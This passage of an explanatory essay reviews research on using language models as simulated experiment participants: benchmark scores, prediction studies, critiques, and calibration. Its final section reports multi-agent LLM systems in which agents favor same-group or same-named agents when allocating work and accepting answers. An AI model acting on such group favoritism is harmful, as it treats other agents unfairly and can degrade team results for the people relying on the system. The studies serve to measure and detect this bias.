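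This works only if the real participants represent the population of interest. It saves effort only if the model can predict which people will show more favoritism. A model that predicts the same number for everyone adds nothing, because the correction cancels its prediction and leaves the average of the real answers. Hullman and colleagues warn that the gains may be modest when people's behavior varies a lot.

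### How well models reproduce human results

HumanStudy-Bench is a platform for testing whether simulated participants reproduce published experiments. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) used it to run 12 human studies on ten models. They gave the models four kinds of participant description, from none to a detailed life story, and scored 45 hypotheses that later research on people had supported.

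One score measures agreement about whether an effect exists and in which direction. For the human data and the simulated data separately, it calculates the probabilities π₊, π₋ and π₀ of a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect, then combines them:

agreement = π₊(human) π₊(model) + π₋(human) π₋(model) + π₀(human) π₀(model)

For instance, if the human data make a positive effect 95 percent likely and no effect 5 percent likely, while the simulated data give those outcomes 10 and 90 percent, agreement is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14. A second score measures how closely the effect sizes agree, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no correspondence.

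The best combination of model and description scored 0.589 for direction, and the best score for size was 0.292. To see what scores were achievable, Liu and colleagues simulated exact repetitions of the human studies, treating the published effects as true, and these scored 0.848 for direction and 0.972 for size. Where people had shown an effect in one direction, half of the model results showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. When the direction was right, 54 percent of the effects large enough to compare were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect.

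Telling a model to act as a human participant didn't improve agreement on average, and a detailed life story improved it for some hypotheses and worsened it for others. In two of the studies, Liu and colleagues also reworded the participant descriptions and instructions without changing their information, and this changed the direction score by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points.

Only one of the suite's 45 hypotheses comes from the minimal-group experiment by Gagnon and Bourhis, so the overall scores are weak evidence about group favoritism in particular.

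Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 preregistered US survey experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in each condition, and used the differences between conditions as predictions. These correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gives a correlation of 0.85.

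The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so memory of published results can't easily explain it. In 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

However, the predicted effects were too large, about twice the real size according to the economist Steve Bickley's commentary on the study. The correlation can still be high, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) also found that models reproduced the direction of several effects in a survey experiment but did not consistently reproduce their size.

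Ashokkumar and colleagues got much better results than HumanStudy-Bench, possibly because the experiments were different. Reading a message and answering a survey question is close to what models already do with text, whereas HumanStudy-Bench includes bargaining games and laboratory tasks that Liu and colleagues had to turn into text. A minimal-group experiment is more like those games and laboratory tasks. A model can also predict that people will favor their own group without doing so itself, so a successful prediction is not evidence that the model has a group bias.

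### The dispute over simulated participants

Anthis and colleagues defended simulation as "a promising research method" in a 2025 position paper. The case for simulation is strong when researchers are deciding what to study next. They can try dozens of versions of a minimal-group task on a model in an afternoon, discover that one instruction is confusing, and save the human participants for the best version. Bickley notes that Ashokkumar and colleagues got the most accurate forecasts by combining the model's predictions with people's.

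Richer information about participants can also help. Hullman and colleagues describe work by Park and colleagues, who used in-depth interviews to simulate 1,000 people. The simulations matched those people's answers to a large US survey 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, object that models generalize to similar wording and not necessarily to similar meaning. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between human and GPT-3.5 ratings of moral scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of those scenarios and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, to give them a very different meaning. In these three examples, a negative rating means the act was judged wrong.

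| Change to the scenario | People, before and after | GPT-4, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him becomes to "shave" him | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Paying debts before buying "things for themselves" becomes "food for their children" | 2.56, −0.32 | 3.70, 3.81 |
| "Broke" a wounded combatant's hand to gain information becomes "took" it | −2.30, −1.16 | −3.94, −2.59 |

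GPT-4 hardly responded to the first two changes but did respond to the third. It is an old model, and a current one may respond to all three. The test is still worth adapting to group bias. A researcher could replace "A5 (Blue team)" with "A5 (blue folder)", so that the color no longer marks a group. If an agent on the Blue team still gave A5 more, its favoritism would come from matching the word "blue" rather than from group membership.

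Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical argument that no feasible training on observations can produce a model that responds like people to every possible input. The argument implies that every such model fails on some inputs, but not that it fails on a particular experiment. They advise checking a model against people in every new application. Other critics reply that researchers who have to collect human data each time might as well use only that data. Calibration partly answers this objection, because researchers can use a small human sample to correct a large simulated one.

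Ashokkumar and colleagues' success with unpublished experiments is evidence that models can predict some new results. It doesn't show that a society of agents will develop as a human society would, because the study's simulated participants answered separately and never influenced one another.

### Agents at work

Researchers who want to predict how agents will behave in deployment don't need to show that the agents resemble people, or even that their bias is a disposition. Favoritism caused by a cue in the prompt will also appear in deployment if the deployment prompt contains the same cue. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses a task that is closer to deployment than dividing points is, because the agents exchange free-form messages and succeed or fail as a team.

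Ordinary details of a system can change the size of the bias. In one of Chen's experiments, favoritism on gpt-4.1-mini was 6.7 points when the prompt hid each agent's wealth and 4.0 when it listed the amounts beside the names. The history effect on the same model fell from 5.95 points in societies of four to 3.49 in societies of eighteen. Chen attributes this drop to the difficulty of working out group membership from names. Flint and colleagues found that a larger population can also strengthen or reverse a preference, so results from a test with eight agents may not hold for a system with a thousand.

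The most direct evidence would come from a copy of the real system, with the same instructions, tools, memory and number of agents. Engineers could assign the group or model names at random and record which agents get work, whose answers the others accept and whether the job succeeds. If agents with certain names still get more work after the names are moved to different agents, the names are causing the unequal treatment. Engineers would have to repeat the test whenever the model changes, and the change may not be their choice. Liu and colleagues had to finish part of their benchmark on Grok 4.3 because Grok 4.1 Fast was no longer available.
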